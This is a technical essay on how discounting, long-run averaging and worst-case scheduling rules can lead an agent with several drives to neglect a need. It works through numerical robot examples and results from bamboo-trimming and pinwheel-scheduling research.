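At step 0, the robot weights a penalty at step t by 0.9ᵗ if it affects the joints and by 0.5ᵗ if it affects the battery. The ratio of the joint weight to the battery weight is 1.8ᵗ, so it nearly doubles at every step. To stick to its original plan, the robot needs to weight its drives differently at each step, but it can't tell which step it is from the levels of charge and oil.

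Pitis therefore lets the weights depend on history. Each objective starts with a weight, and after every step the agent multiplies that weight by the objective's own discount factor divided by a discount factor for the agent as a whole. If we set the overall factor, which the theory leaves open, to 0.9, the weight on the joints stays at 1, while the weight on the battery shrinks to 0.56 after one step and 0.17 after three. At step 3, the trip's penalty of 10 counts as only 1.7. Going immediately is worth 7.3 and waiting another step is worth 7.2, so the robot goes, as it planned to at the start.

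But the weights keep changing after the trip. By step 10, harm to the joints counts about 357 times as much as equal harm to the battery, and the short-sighted battery drive may now be neglected. Suppose a fault begins to harm the battery by 20 per step, and repairing it would harm the joints by 1, once. Discounted at 0.5, lasting relief from the fault is worth 20 to the battery. If the fault appears at step 0, the robot repairs it immediately. If it appears at step 5, the relief counts as 1.06, and the repair is barely worthwhile. At step 6 the relief counts as only 0.59, so the robot leaves the fault alone. Since the ratio only grows, the robot will never repair the fault, so the remedy for endlessly postponing one need has led it to abandon the other.

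Bahmani and colleagues show that this shift towards patience is general. The best strategy for the sum of discounted payoffs only needs to keep track of how many steps have passed. After a finite number of steps, it optimizes for the most patient party and uses the others' payoffs only to break ties.

Pitis describes the problem as a dictatorship of the first period, since the agent's initial preferences govern everything it does later. The paper considers one compromise, in which the agent commits to a plan for N steps and then makes a new one. For the robot, N must be at least 4, because if N is 3, it replans just as the trip is due and postpones it by another three steps.

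The underlying choice is between two properties that *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) distinguishes. *Time consistency* means that a plan that is best today is still best later. *Time invariance* means that preferences stay the same when every date moves by the same amount. Exponential discounting gives a single drive both properties. A robot that resets its weights at every step keeps time invariance but never gets its oil. A robot that uses Pitis's weights keeps time consistency but treats the same fault differently depending on when it occurs.

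### Commitment and planning for later selves

When an agent's preferences change over time, "the best policy" can mean more than one thing, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out. The designer has to decide whether the agent should follow its first plan, replan naively at every step, or take its own later choices into account.

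The simplest way to hold an agent to its first plan is to stop it from replanning. If the robot with two discount factors has to carry out the plan it made at step 0, it goes for oil at step 3. But it then can't respond to new information. Suppose a blocked path raises the penalty for the trip from 10 to 100. The trip is no longer worthwhile even by the standards of step 0, since the penalty counts as 12.5 and the relief as 6.6, but the robot must go anyway. Pitis's weights avoid this particular problem because they commit the robot to its original preferences rather than to an action.

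An agent may also have to want the commitment. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that only sophisticated people would choose to restrict their own later options, for instance by joining a savings club. A naive robot would not choose such a commitment because it expects to go at the next step anyway, so its designer would have to impose one.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tests a form of consistency in learning agents that discount future rewards hyperbolically, meaning steeply at first and then more gently. Two agents received the time step as an input. One used it to keep its preferences consistent, while the other kept its inconsistent weights. The consistent agent got higher average scores in 33 of 50 Atari games. This is a moderate advantage, and game scores don't show whether either agent would have left a need unmet.

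A robot without a step counter could instead commit to a lottery. If the robot with two discount factors goes for oil with a probability of 15% at each step, the chance that it never goes is zero. The expected value is about 3.1, compared with 5.3 for the best plan and 0 for never going. Bahmani and colleagues find that a lottery also beats every fixed rule without memory in the hotel example. The robot would still need a way to bind itself to the result, because at each step it would prefer to wait.

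Instead of committing to a plan, an agent can plan around its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own preferences, and look for a policy that no player would want to depart from. They prove that at least one such policy exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be several, and some may be better than others. The example with the growing reward has exactly two. In one, the agent is willing to take the reward at odd steps and gets 1/2, and in the other it is willing at even steps and gets 2/3.

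This kind of planning can also make an agent act too early. In another example from *Doing It Now or Later*, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Saturday would be best overall. But a sophisticated student with β = 0.5 foresees that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write a worse one on Friday.

Accurate self-prediction doesn't always get the need served. It works for the robot with β = 0.5, which counts going now as a loss of 10 and never going as a loss of 49.5. At β = 0.1, never going would count as a loss of only 9.9. No later self would make the trip, and a sophisticated robot would predict this and never go. The robot with two discount factors also never goes, because going now is worth −1 and never going is worth 0. It would like to go in three steps, but it can foresee that it won't want to when the time comes. Self-prediction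 stops these robots from planning trips they won't make, but they need a commitment to get any oil.

Trust in later selves can cause endless delay even without present bias or mixed discount factors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the *procrastination paradox*, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason put tasks off forever because they can always do them later. In the standard example, someone must eventually press a button, but each agent in an endless series leaves it alone because it concludes that a later agent will press it. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* says the error arises because there is no last agent on whom the reasoning could rest. If the series has to end, because the universe is finite or the first agent built in a limit, an agent does press the button.

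## Long-run average cost

Discounting gives a cost less weight the later it comes. The *average cost* gives every step equal weight. It is the value that

(C₀ + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₜ₋₁)/t

approaches as the number of steps, t, grows without limit. A robot whose dry joints cost 1 at every step has an average cost of 1. If the joints are dry only at every other step, the average is 1/2.

Sometimes the running average never settles. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of ones and zeros in alternating runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the ones are steps with dry joints, the share of such steps so far swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A cautious designer can use the higher figure as the long-run average cost. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) uses the lower figure for rewards, which is the same precaution.

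### Average cost or a high discount factor

With discounting, the robot went for oil only if γ was above 0.909, and the designer can't work out which γ to use from the robot or its joints. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes γ as a typically "unphysical" setting that researchers have to tune. *EVAL* (2025) argues that discounting is often only a stand-in for the real objective, and that it can lead to "disastrous outcomes" in tasks without an end. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the best discounted policy can depend on where the agent starts, which should not matter much over an endless run.

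The robot example shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose each service lasts 20 steps and γ is 0.9. When the joints are dry, the trip costs 10 now and brings relief worth only 7.9, so the robot doesn't go. But if we average the discounted cost from each of the 20 steps in the service cycle, it is 5 with regular oiling and 10 with permanently dry joints. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) shows that, in general, averaging a policy's discounted values over the states it visits in the long run gives its average reward times a constant, so γ doesn't affect how policies rank.

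Defenders of discounting reply that a γ close to 1 gives nearly the same answer. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) scores agents by their average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, which researchers understand better. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains why this can work. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted average whose weights become more even as γ approaches 1. For permanently dry joints, this weighted average is always 1. For a lasting repair, it is 1.1 at γ = 0.9, 0.11 at γ = 0.99 and 0.011 at γ = 0.999, approaching the repair's long-run average of 0.

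A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it has the best discounted total for every γ sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that each finite problem has a threshold they call the *Blackwell discount factor*. For any γ above it, every policy with the best discounted total is Blackwell-optimal. For the robot's lasting repair, the threshold is the break-even value, 10/11.

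In larger problems nobody knows the threshold in advance. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a γ that is always high enough, but it is extremely conservative. For a robot with only two states, dry and oiled, their formula gives about 0.99999999997. Trying a few values of γ may not help either, because the same paper constructs problems in which the best policy switches back and forth arbitrarily many times as γ rises towards 1.

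Kazemi and colleagues point out that most discounted learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1, because a computer with limited precision may then select a policy that has the best average but is not Blackwell-optimal if γ is too high. The defenders are right that a suitable γ exists, but the designer still has to find it.

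### One-off and recurring prices

Under long-run averaging, the one-time cost of a service that lasts forever cannot cause neglect, because it is divided by an ever larger number of steps. The robot that went for oil has an average cost of 0.011 after 1,000 steps and 0 in the limit, and the limit would still be 0 if the trip's cost were a million. A lasting repair is therefore always worth making, even if it saves only 0.001 per step. A discounting robot would make that repair at a cost of 10 only if its γ were above 0.9999.

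One-off harms, including death, vanish from the average in the same way. If the robot's joints seize up and its costs then stop, its average cost is 0. Oiling the joints every 20 steps costs an average of 0.5 per step, so the robot does better to seize up. Under discounting, a large enough one-off penalty for death could prevent this, but no one-off penalty changes the long-run average. The designer has to add a cost at every step after death, as Thomas and colleagues did with their failure state. Here, any cost above 0.5 per step is enough.

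A *recurring price* doesn't vanish, because the robot pays it again each time the need returns. If a service lasts m steps and the robot renews it just in time, the price is 10/m per step. At m = 20 that is 0.5, which is less than the 1 per step for dry joints, so the robot keeps its joints oiled. At m = 5 the price is 2 per step, and the robot abandons them. Going less often doesn't help. If it goes every n steps, with n at least 5, it pays 10 and has dry joints for n − 5 steps, for an average of

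(10 + n − 5)/n = 1 + 5/n

This is above 1 for every n, so never going is better than any regular schedule.

Minimising the average cost can also produce a chronic shortfall. At m = 10, a full service has an average cost of 1 per step, the same as dry joints. If a spray has a cost of 2 and halves the penalty for 10 steps, the average is 0.2 for the spray plus 0.5 for the remaining penalty. This total of 0.7 is the lowest available, so the robot keeps using the spray and half of the deficit remains forever.

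An accumulating drive keeps the robot from abandoning the need. Suppose each service resets the penalty to 0 at the next step, after which it rises by 1 per step. If the robot goes every n steps, the penalties in each cycle run from 0 to n − 1, so the average cost per step is (n − 1)/2 + 10/n.

| Steps between services | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 5.5 | 4.33 | 4 | 4 | 4.17 | 5.5 | 10 |

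The best interval between trips is 4 or 5 steps. If the robot never goes, the average cost rises without limit. A larger penalty per trip lengthens the best interval but never makes it infinite. For a penalty of k, the best interval is about √(2k) steps, which is 45 steps when k is 1,000.

If a drive saturates, abandonment can again be the best policy. When the penalty stops rising at 3, lifelong neglect averages 3, while going every n steps averages 3 + 4/n for any n of at least 3. The robot has a reason to go only if the ceiling is above 4, the best average that regular service can achieve.

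### Delays that leave the average unchanged

What happens in any finite stretch of time does not affect the long-run average. If the robot leaves its joints dry for a million steps and then makes a lasting repair, its average cost is 0, the same as if it had made the repair immediately. Najib states formally that removing any finite number of steps from the start of a history leaves the average unchanged.

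Using long-run average cost can also make learning harder. Suppose that at each step the robot goes for a lasting repair with probability p. Its average cost is 1 if p is 0, but drops to 0 for any p above 0, because the robot eventually goes. A robot with p at one in a million therefore has the same average cost as one that goes immediately, although its expected wait is a million steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient-based methods inefficient, since these methods improve a policy through small changes.

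Real robots don't run forever, and over a working life of two million steps, a million-step delay raises the average from almost 0 to about 0.5. Hutter considers indifference to timing acceptable when an agent has a finite lifetime, but potentially catastrophic when the lifetime is infinite. His example is again a single reward that grows towards 1 while the agent waits. An agent with a known lifetime should collect it at the last step. As the lifetime grows, that step comes later, and in the limit the agent never collects the reward.

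Long-run average cost gives no weight to a need that calls for only one temporary intervention. If a fault adds 1 to the cost at each step for a million steps and then clears up by itself, repairing it has no effect on the long-run average.

### Growing gaps

The average also permits waits that grow without limit. Suppose a robot's oil deficit accumulates until it oils its joints, which it can do at no cost. It does so at every step, except that it skips n steps in a row starting at step 2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. During each of these periods the deficit rises from 1 to n, and then the robot oils its joints again.

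| Bout | Starts at step | Total deficit so far | Average deficit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1,024 | 220 | 0.21 |
| 20th | 1,048,576 | 1,540 | 0.0015 |
| 30th | 1,073,741,824 | 4,960 | 0.0000046 |

The total grows roughly as n³/6, but the elapsed time doubles from one bout to the next, so the average tends to 0. This is the same long-run average as for a robot that never neglects its joints, even though the waits and the worst deficit grow without limit.

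The bouts can be much longer than this. If they last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and start at steps 1,000, one million and one billion, the average after the third is about 0.0005. A bout of L steps adds about L²/2 to the total, so the average tends to 0 if the bouts are this rare and L grows more slowly than the square root of the elapsed time. When a drive saturates, the robot can neglect the need for even longer, because each extra step adds no more than the drive's ceiling.

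Rare bouts like these can also interrupt the schedule of one trip every four steps without changing its average cost of 4. Under the long-run average, accumulation therefore rules out the permanent neglect of a need, but it still allows the gaps between trips to keep growing.

The average does not show how long each bout of neglect lasts, even when neglect takes up half of the time. Another of Hutter's sequences has alternating runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Joints that follow this pattern, oiled for 1 step, dry for 2, oiled for 3, dry for 4 and so on, have a long-run average cost of 1/2, the same as joints that are dry at every other step.

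In some problems, growing gaps are the only way to get the best average. Kazemi et al. and Najib give closely related examples, which we can restate for a robot that earns 1 for each step of work and 0 for each step of oiling. The robot must oil its joints infinitely often and earn the highest average possible under that requirement. If it oils them every b steps, it averages 1 − 1/b, so a longer interval would always earn more. In Najib's version, the robot works for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on, with one step of oiling after each stretch of work. Its average is about 0.995 after ten rounds and exactly 1 in the limit. This policy meets both requirements, which no policy with a maximum wait between oilings can do.

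The gaps stay bounded if the designer accepts slightly less than the best average and limits the robot's memory. Najib proves that a robot with finite memory can achieve an average as close to 1 as the designer likes, but an average of 1 − 1/b requires at least b/2 memory states.

In Kazemi and colleagues' learning method, the agent is called at random, with a small probability β at each step, to show that it can still do the required task, and it incurs a penalty at every step until it does. With a small enough β and large enough penalties, the best policy comes within any chosen margin of the optimal average. If β then shrinks towards 0 over time, the agent reaches the optimum, but the calls become ever rarer. Window objectives are stricter because they require a good average within stretches of limited length. *Looking at Mean-Payoff through Foggy Windows* (2015) notes that a good long-run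 average does not generally guarantee them.

### Averaging the fall in a drive

If the reward is the fall in an agent's total drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, maximising average reward also fails to distinguish between policies that keep the drives bounded. Without discounting, these rewards *telescope*, meaning that the middle terms cancel, leaving D₀ − D_T after T steps. If the drives stay bounded, the average therefore tends to 0 as T grows. A robot that repairs its joints immediately, one that never repairs them and one whose deficit alternates between 0 and 1,000 all have an average reward of 0. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, where the climbs and descents add up to the difference in height between the start and the finish, whatever the route.

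Only a drive that keeps growing can affect the long-run average reward, and it has to grow quickly. If the drive rises by 1 at every step, the average reward is −1. If it rises as the square root of time, it reaches 1,000 after a million steps, but the average reward is only −0.001 and keeps approaching 0.

This cancellation is useful in reward shaping. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) points out that shaping leaves the total reward around any loop unchanged, so a designer can add hints without changing which policy is best under the main reward. But an agent rewarded only for drive reduction has no main reward for the hints to support.

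Using a γ just below 1 avoids the problem. In Keramati and Gutkin's identity, the amount subtracted from D₀ approaches the average drive as γ approaches 1. The discounted total of the rewards therefore keeps information about the drives, which averaging the rewards removes.

A mismatch between the reward and the learning rule can even make neglect the better choice. The standard shaping term for a discounting agent is Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits terms of this kind into a part that telescopes and a remainder that depends on the path. For drives, the remainder is (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁, a small bonus for being away from the target. This bonus cancels out under discounting but remains in a long-run average. With γ = 0.99 in the formula, a robot earns 0.01 per step if its joints stay permanently dry and 0 if they are repaired, so a robot that maximises this average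 keeps its joints dry.

### Bias and Blackwell optimality as tie-breakers

In many of these failures, a good policy and a bad one have the same average. *Bias* can break some of these ties. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it as the sum of the differences between each step's reward and the long-run average. In terms of costs, it is a policy's total cost beyond its average rate. A *bias-optimal* policy has the best bias among the policies with the best average.

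This criterion penalizes finite delays. The robot's excess cost is 11 if it makes a lasting repair immediately and 1,000,011 if it waits a million steps first. The criterion also rules out the bouts of neglect at steps 2ⁿ, because their total deficit grows without limit, while constant oiling costs nothing.

With drive-reduction rewards, bias is the starting drive minus the long-run average drive. Under bias optimality, the robot therefore has a reason to repair its joints but no reason to hurry, because repairing them after a thousand steps leaves the same long-run average drive as repairing them now.

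Blackwell optimality is stricter than average and bias optimality, which are the first two levels of a series called *n-discount optimality*. To compare two policies at level n, we multiply the difference between their discounted values by (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ and let γ approach 1. Level −1 compares averages, level 0 compares biases, and higher levels compare smaller differences in timing. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every level, so it makes the lasting repair immediately even when the reward is the fall in the drive.

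But these criteria break ties by cost, which can favour neglect. Suppose a service is available only once, costs 10 and spares the robot exactly 10 steps of penalty. Serving and not serving have the same average and the same bias. At level 1, not serving is better by 55, because the cost of serving comes before the penalties it prevents. With the fading drive from the first example, both choices have an average of 0, and lifelong neglect ranks higher under bias optimality because its total cost is lower. When the accumulating drive makes intervals of 4 and 5 steps equally good on average, bias optimality selects 5, because the longer interval delays the cost of the trip.

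A tie-breaker can also select permanent neglect over trips at ever longer intervals. When a service lasts only 5 steps (m = 5), both policies have an average cost of 1. Each trip adds 10 to the total cost and removes only 5, so bias optimality selects the policy that makes no trips. No tie-breaker can produce regular service at m = 5, because every regular schedule has a higher average cost than neglect. To prevent neglect, the designer has to lower the recurring cost of trips, raise the penalty for dry joints, or limit each drive's average cost before combining the drives.

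Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting as a tie-breaker. They train language models to solve mathematics problems and discount the reward for a correct answer by the length of the reasoning. For γ close enough to 1, the best policy maximises accuracy first and then keeps successful answers short. In their experiments, answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy.

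If γ is too low, the tie-breaker overrides the main aim. In one version of their theoretical example, a fast policy succeeds 90% of the time in two steps, while a slower one always succeeds but is equally likely to take three or four steps. Below a γ of about 0.93, the fast policy has the higher discounted value. A designer who uses a high γ to make a robot prompt as well as reliable runs the same risk.

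Blackwell's guarantee also requires a finite number of states. Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that, without further assumptions, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when there are infinitely many states. A drive that accumulates without a ceiling creates infinitely many states, since each level of the drive is a separate state. The theorem also does not carry over directly to risk-sensitive criteria, because the best discounted policy may then keep changing over time.

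## Per-step worst-case rules

When the robot left its joints dry in rare but ever longer bouts, its worst deficit grew without limit, but the long-run average didn't show this. A *per-step worst-case rule* counts only the largest drive, so the good steps between the bouts can't make up for the bad ones.

### Three rules with one name

At least three different rules go by this name. The *limit rule* requires every drive to stay at or below a fixed limit at every step. The *minimax rule* ranks histories by the highest value any drive ever reaches, and the lowest peak is best. The *serve-the-highest rule* is an instruction to serve whichever drive is highest now, without looking ahead or ranking histories.

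The robot with dry joints has a joint drive of 1 and a battery drive of 0, and a trip for oil raises the battery drive to 10 for one step. Under the serve-the-highest rule it goes immediately, because 1 is more than 0. Under the minimax rule it never goes, because the peak is 10 if it goes and 1 if it stays, however long the joints stay dry. A limit of 5 forbids the trip but allows the dry joints. A discounting robot would go for any γ above 0.909, so for those values two of the three worst-case rules are worse for the joints than discounting.

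If the joint drive instead accumulates, rising by 1 per step, the trip still has a peak of 10 whenever the robot makes it, so under the minimax rule the robot can wait until the joint drive reaches 10, but no longer. Under a limit of 5, the robot has no acceptable plan, because making the trip breaks the limit and neglect eventually does too.

These rules all concern the worst moment in time, which is separate from the worst case over chance. An agent that assumes the worst possible luck can still discount the future. If nothing in its environment is random, it behaves exactly like an ordinary discounting agent and abandons its joints at γ = 0.9. An agent can also minimise its peak drive while averaging over luck. If one plan always has a peak of 5, and another has a peak of 2 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, this agent picks the second plan because its expected peak is only 3.8. An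 agent that also guards against bad luck picks the first, because its peak never exceeds 5.

In an endless run with random failures, the limit and minimax rules can stop working. If each attempt to oil the joints has a 10% chance of failing, the robot will eventually have ten failures in a row, and later a hundred. No policy can then keep an accumulating drive below any limit forever, and all policies have the same infinite peak. A designer has to set a weaker requirement, such as a small chance of passing the limit within a year.

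### Why an accumulating drive can't wait forever

Without such failures, the limit rule prevents both abandonment and growing gaps. If a drive grows by 0.1 per step and the limit is 5, the robot must serve the need at least once every 50 steps. The minimax rule has the same effect whenever some schedule has a finite peak, because a drive that grows forever would eventually exceed that peak.

The serve-the-highest rule prevents permanent neglect if serving a drive returns it to 0. Suppose the robot stops oiling its joints, and the joint drive has risen to some height b. From then on, the robot serves only drives at least as high as b, so each service removes at least b from the total of the other drives. Once b exceeds the other drives' combined growth per step, their total falls at every step. It can't fall forever, so eventually the joint drive is the highest and the robot oils its joints.

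Suppose a robot has a fast need whose drive grows by 0.9 per step and a slow need whose drive grows by 0.1. At the end of each step, the robot serves the need with the higher drive. The table gives the drives just before each service.

| Step | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast need | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Slow need | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Robot serves | fast | fast | slow | fast | fast |

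The robot serves the slow need every ten steps. Each time, the fast need misses a turn and its drive reaches the peak of 1.8. The drives are equal at step 9, and the tie goes to the fast need. If ties went to the slow need, the robot would serve it every nine steps, and the peak would still be 1.8.

The units matter because the rule compares drives directly. If the designer doubles the numbers for the slow need, so that its drive grows by 0.2 each step, the robot serves it every five steps.

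The minimax rule allows a wider range of schedules for the slow need. Serving it at every other step gives a peak of 1.8, and so does serving it only every 18 steps, so the rule treats these schedules as equally good.

### Bamboo garden trimming

Computer scientists study an exact version of this problem, called *bamboo garden trimming*. *Perpetual maintenance of machines with different urgency requirements* (Gąsieniec, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2022) describes a garden of bamboo plants that each grow at their own fixed rate. At the end of each day, a robotic gardener cuts one plant to the ground. Its goal is to minimize the greatest height any plant ever reaches, which is the minimax rule. The plants represent machines that need regular servicing, with faster-growing plants representing more urgent machines.

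Let H be the sum of the growth rates. No schedule can keep every plant below H forever. If one did, the garden would grow by H each day while the gardener removed less than H, so the total height would keep rising until some plant reached H. In some gardens, a schedule can keep every plant at or below H. With growth rates of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, H is 1, and cutting the plants in the repeating order 1, 2, 1, 3 keeps them all at or below 1.

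In other gardens the best peak is close to 2H. Bilò, Gualà and colleagues (2020), in *Cutting Bamboo Down to Size*, consider two plants with growth rates of 1 − ε and ε. Whenever the gardener cuts the slow plant, the fast one grows for two days between cuts, so the peak is at least 2 − 2ε. For growth rates of 0.9 and 0.1 this minimum is 1.8, so the robot in the table did as well as any robot that keeps serving both needs can.

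The lowest achievable peak is never more than 2H. An agent can therefore keep any number of accumulating drives bounded, however fast they grow, as long as each service resets a drive to zero. If a service removes at most 1 unit and the drives together grow by 1.2 per step, their total rises by at least 0.2 per step, and at least one drive must grow without limit.

### How well serving the highest works

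For many years nobody knew how high a plant could get if the gardener always cut the tallest. If we scale the growth rates so that H = 1, the early upper bound for n plants was

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This grows roughly as the logarithm of n. It is about 6.2 for 100 plants and 15.4 for a million.

Bilò and colleagues proved a bound of 9, the first that doesn't depend on the number of plants. In their proof, while a plant waits at a height of 3 or more, every cut must remove at least 3 units. The garden grows by only 1 unit a day, so at most a third of those cuts can go to plants that the gardener has already cut during the wait. The rest go to plants not yet cut during the wait, and the gardener soon runs out of those. Kuszmaul (2022) lowered the bound to 4 in *Bamboo Trimming Revisited*, and this is still the best known. The bound of 4 is lower than the logarithmic one in gardens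 of 12 or more plants, while the bound of 9 is lower only from about 1,700 plants.

An extensive computer search had suggested that the worst possible peak was 2. Jasińska, Kuszmaul and Lee (2026), in *Strengths and Limitations of Greedy in Cup Games*, disproved this by constructing a garden in which the tallest plant reaches 2.076. The worst possible peak is therefore between 2.076 and 4. For a need with a growth rate of 0.1, a peak of at most 4 means a wait of at most 40 steps, so serving the highest need also rules out growing gaps.

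A slightly different rule guarantees a peak of at most 2. Among the plants that are at least 1 unit tall, the gardener cuts the one that would reach 2 soonest. With growth rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the slow plant again gets a cut every ten days, but the fast plant gets one only every second day. The fast plant's average height before the daily cut is 1.35, compared with 0.99 when the gardener always cuts the tallest, although the peak is 1.8 under both rules.

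Always cutting the tallest plant can also break a height limit that another schedule would meet. In an example adapted from Gąsieniec and colleagues, three plants grow by 0.36, 0.25 and 0.25 a day, and the limit is 1. Repeating the order 1, 2, 1, 3 keeps every plant within the limit. A gardener who always cuts the tallest starts with the order 1, 2, 3 instead, because on day 3 the third plant is at 0.75 and the first is at only 0.72. On day 4 the first plant reaches 1.08.

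Serving the highest drive does better when growth rates can change. In the *cup game*, which Jasińska and colleagues also analyse, an opponent decides at every step how to divide 1 unit of water among n cups, and the player then empties one cup or removes up to 1 unit from it. The worst case here covers whatever the environment might do at every step. The lowest limit the player can guarantee on the water in any cup is 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about 6.2 for 100 cups, and serving the fullest cup achieves it.

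That result depends on accurate readings. If the player can remove at most 1 unit and a reading can be up to twice the true level, the worst peak grows as the square root of the number of cups. If readings are too high by at most a fixed amount, the peak still grows only logarithmically. For a robot that serves its highest drive, a sensor with a large percentage error is therefore more dangerous than one with a fixed error.

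### When an agent can meet all its needs

Under the limit rule, the problem is to find out whether any schedule satisfies the rule. A drive that grows by h per step stays within a limit L if the robot serves it at least every L/h steps, rounded down to a whole number. This number is the need's *period*. Van Ee (2020), in *A 12/7-approximation algorithm for the discrete Bamboo Garden Trimming problem*, uses this kind of conversion from limits to periods to turn bamboo trimming into *pinwheel scheduling*, where the agent does one task a day and must do each task at least once in any run of days as long as that task's period.

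With growth rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a limit of 1.8 gives periods of 2 and 18, which are easy to schedule. A limit of 1.7 gives periods of 1 and 17, so the fast need takes up every step and leaves none for the slow need.

The *density* of a set of periods is the sum of 1/period over all tasks, which is the share of days the tasks need together. No schedule works if the density is above 1, and one always exists if it is at most 5/6. Chan and Chin conjectured the 5/6 bound in the early 1990s, and Akitoshi Kawamura proved it in 2024. *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound* (Fujiwara, Gutowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to fractional periods. A task with a period of 3.5, for example, must come up at least once in any four consecutive days and at least twice in any seven.

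The proof relies on *folding*, which replaces the two tasks that have the longest periods with a single task whose period is half the shorter of the two. The two original tasks then take turns in its slots. Repeated folding reduces any large problem to one with nine tasks, and a computer checked that 14,287 explicit schedules cover all the small cases.

Between 5/6 and 1, the density alone doesn't determine whether a schedule exists. Periods of 2, 4 and 4 have a density of 1, and repeating the order 1, 2, 1, 3 works. But Fujiwara and colleagues explain that periods of 2, 3 and x never work, however large x is. If the agent did the third task on any day after day one, it would have to do the first task on the day before and the day after, so it would go three days in a row without doing the second task. With x = 1,000, about a sixth of the days appear to be free, but the agent can't use any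 of them for the third task.

A strict limit on some needs can therefore force an agent to abandon another. Gąsieniec and colleagues give an example with growth rates of 7/15, 1/3 and 1/5. The order 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3 keeps all three drives within a limit of 4/3. If the designer lowers the limit to 1.3, perhaps to protect all three needs, the periods become 2, 3 and 6, one of the impossible cases. A robot that keeps the first two drives below 4/3 ends up alternating between them forever, while the third grows without bound.

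*NP-Hardness and a PTAS for the Pinwheel Problem* (Kleinberg and Mishra, 2026) proves that deciding whether a set of periods has a schedule is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. The paper also gives an algorithm for an approximate version of the problem. With a 10% margin, for example, the algorithm shows either that the periods have no schedule or that they would have one if each were 10% longer. Its running time grows linearly with the number of tasks, but very quickly as the margin shrinks.

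A limit as generous as 2H avoids the difficulty, because the periods before rounding then have a density of exactly 1/2. Rounding each period down to a power of 2 less than doubles its share, so the density stays below 1. Periods that are all powers of 2 always fit if their density is at most 1. This is also why the best peak in a bamboo garden is never more than 2H.

If a set of whole-number periods has a schedule, it also has a repeating one whose cycle is no longer than the product of the periods. A robot with periods of 2, 4 and 6 therefore never needs a cycle longer than 48 steps. Letting the gaps grow can't help it, although growing gaps were sometimes the only way to achieve the best long-run average.

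Mendoza-Cadena, Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Perpetual Scheduling*, show that a peak of at most 2 is still possible when an agent can serve any k needs per step and the growth rates suit that capacity. Restrictions on which needs can be served together can make this impossible. An example from one of their constructions has ten actions and 252 needs, and each need responds to a different set of five actions. Every action serves half of the needs, and every drive grows by 1/2 per step, so the capacity seems sufficient. But whichever actions the agent takes in the first five steps, some need responds only to the others, so its drive reaches 2.5. In larger examples, the unavoidable peak grows with the logarithm of the number of needs.

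### Neglect that passes every check

These guarantees no longer hold when a drive saturates. If the joint drive stops rising at 4 and the limit is 5, the robot can leave its joints dry forever and still pass every check.

The other two rules can fail in the same way. Suppose the battery drive grows by 5 per step, the joint drive grows by 1 but stops at 4, and the robot can serve one need per step. The battery drive is 5 before every service, so a robot that serves the highest drive always picks the battery. A robot following the minimax rule also always picks the battery, because oiling the joints even once would let the battery drive reach 10. That would also break a limit of 5. Under all three rules, the robot therefore permanently abandons its joints. If the joint drive kept rising, it would overtake the battery drive at the sixth step, and a robot that serves the highest drive would oil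 its joints.

A designer can set the limit below the drive's ceiling, as long as some schedule can meet the resulting periods. The designer can instead limit the wait itself, which has no ceiling.

A limit also permits chronic shortfall, because a robot can hold its joint drive at 4.9 forever without breaking a limit of 5. The minimax rule ranks this robot above one whose joint drive climbs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0, although the second robot's drive averages only 2.5. A robot that also tries to save oil will tend to stay just below the limit, because the limit rule doesn't reward it for reducing the drive further. Lowering the limit to 2 would still let the robot hold its drive at 1.9 forever. The serve-the-highest rule doesn't prevent this either, because it determines which need the robot serves but not how much oil it adds.

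The minimax rule also weakens after an accident. If a fault once pushes the battery drive to 20, the highest drive ever reached stays at 20 or more whatever the robot does next. A joint drive that grows by 0.1 per step can then go 200 steps between services without raising that maximum. The designer could reset the maximum after each accident, or average each step's highest drive over time instead of taking the maximum.

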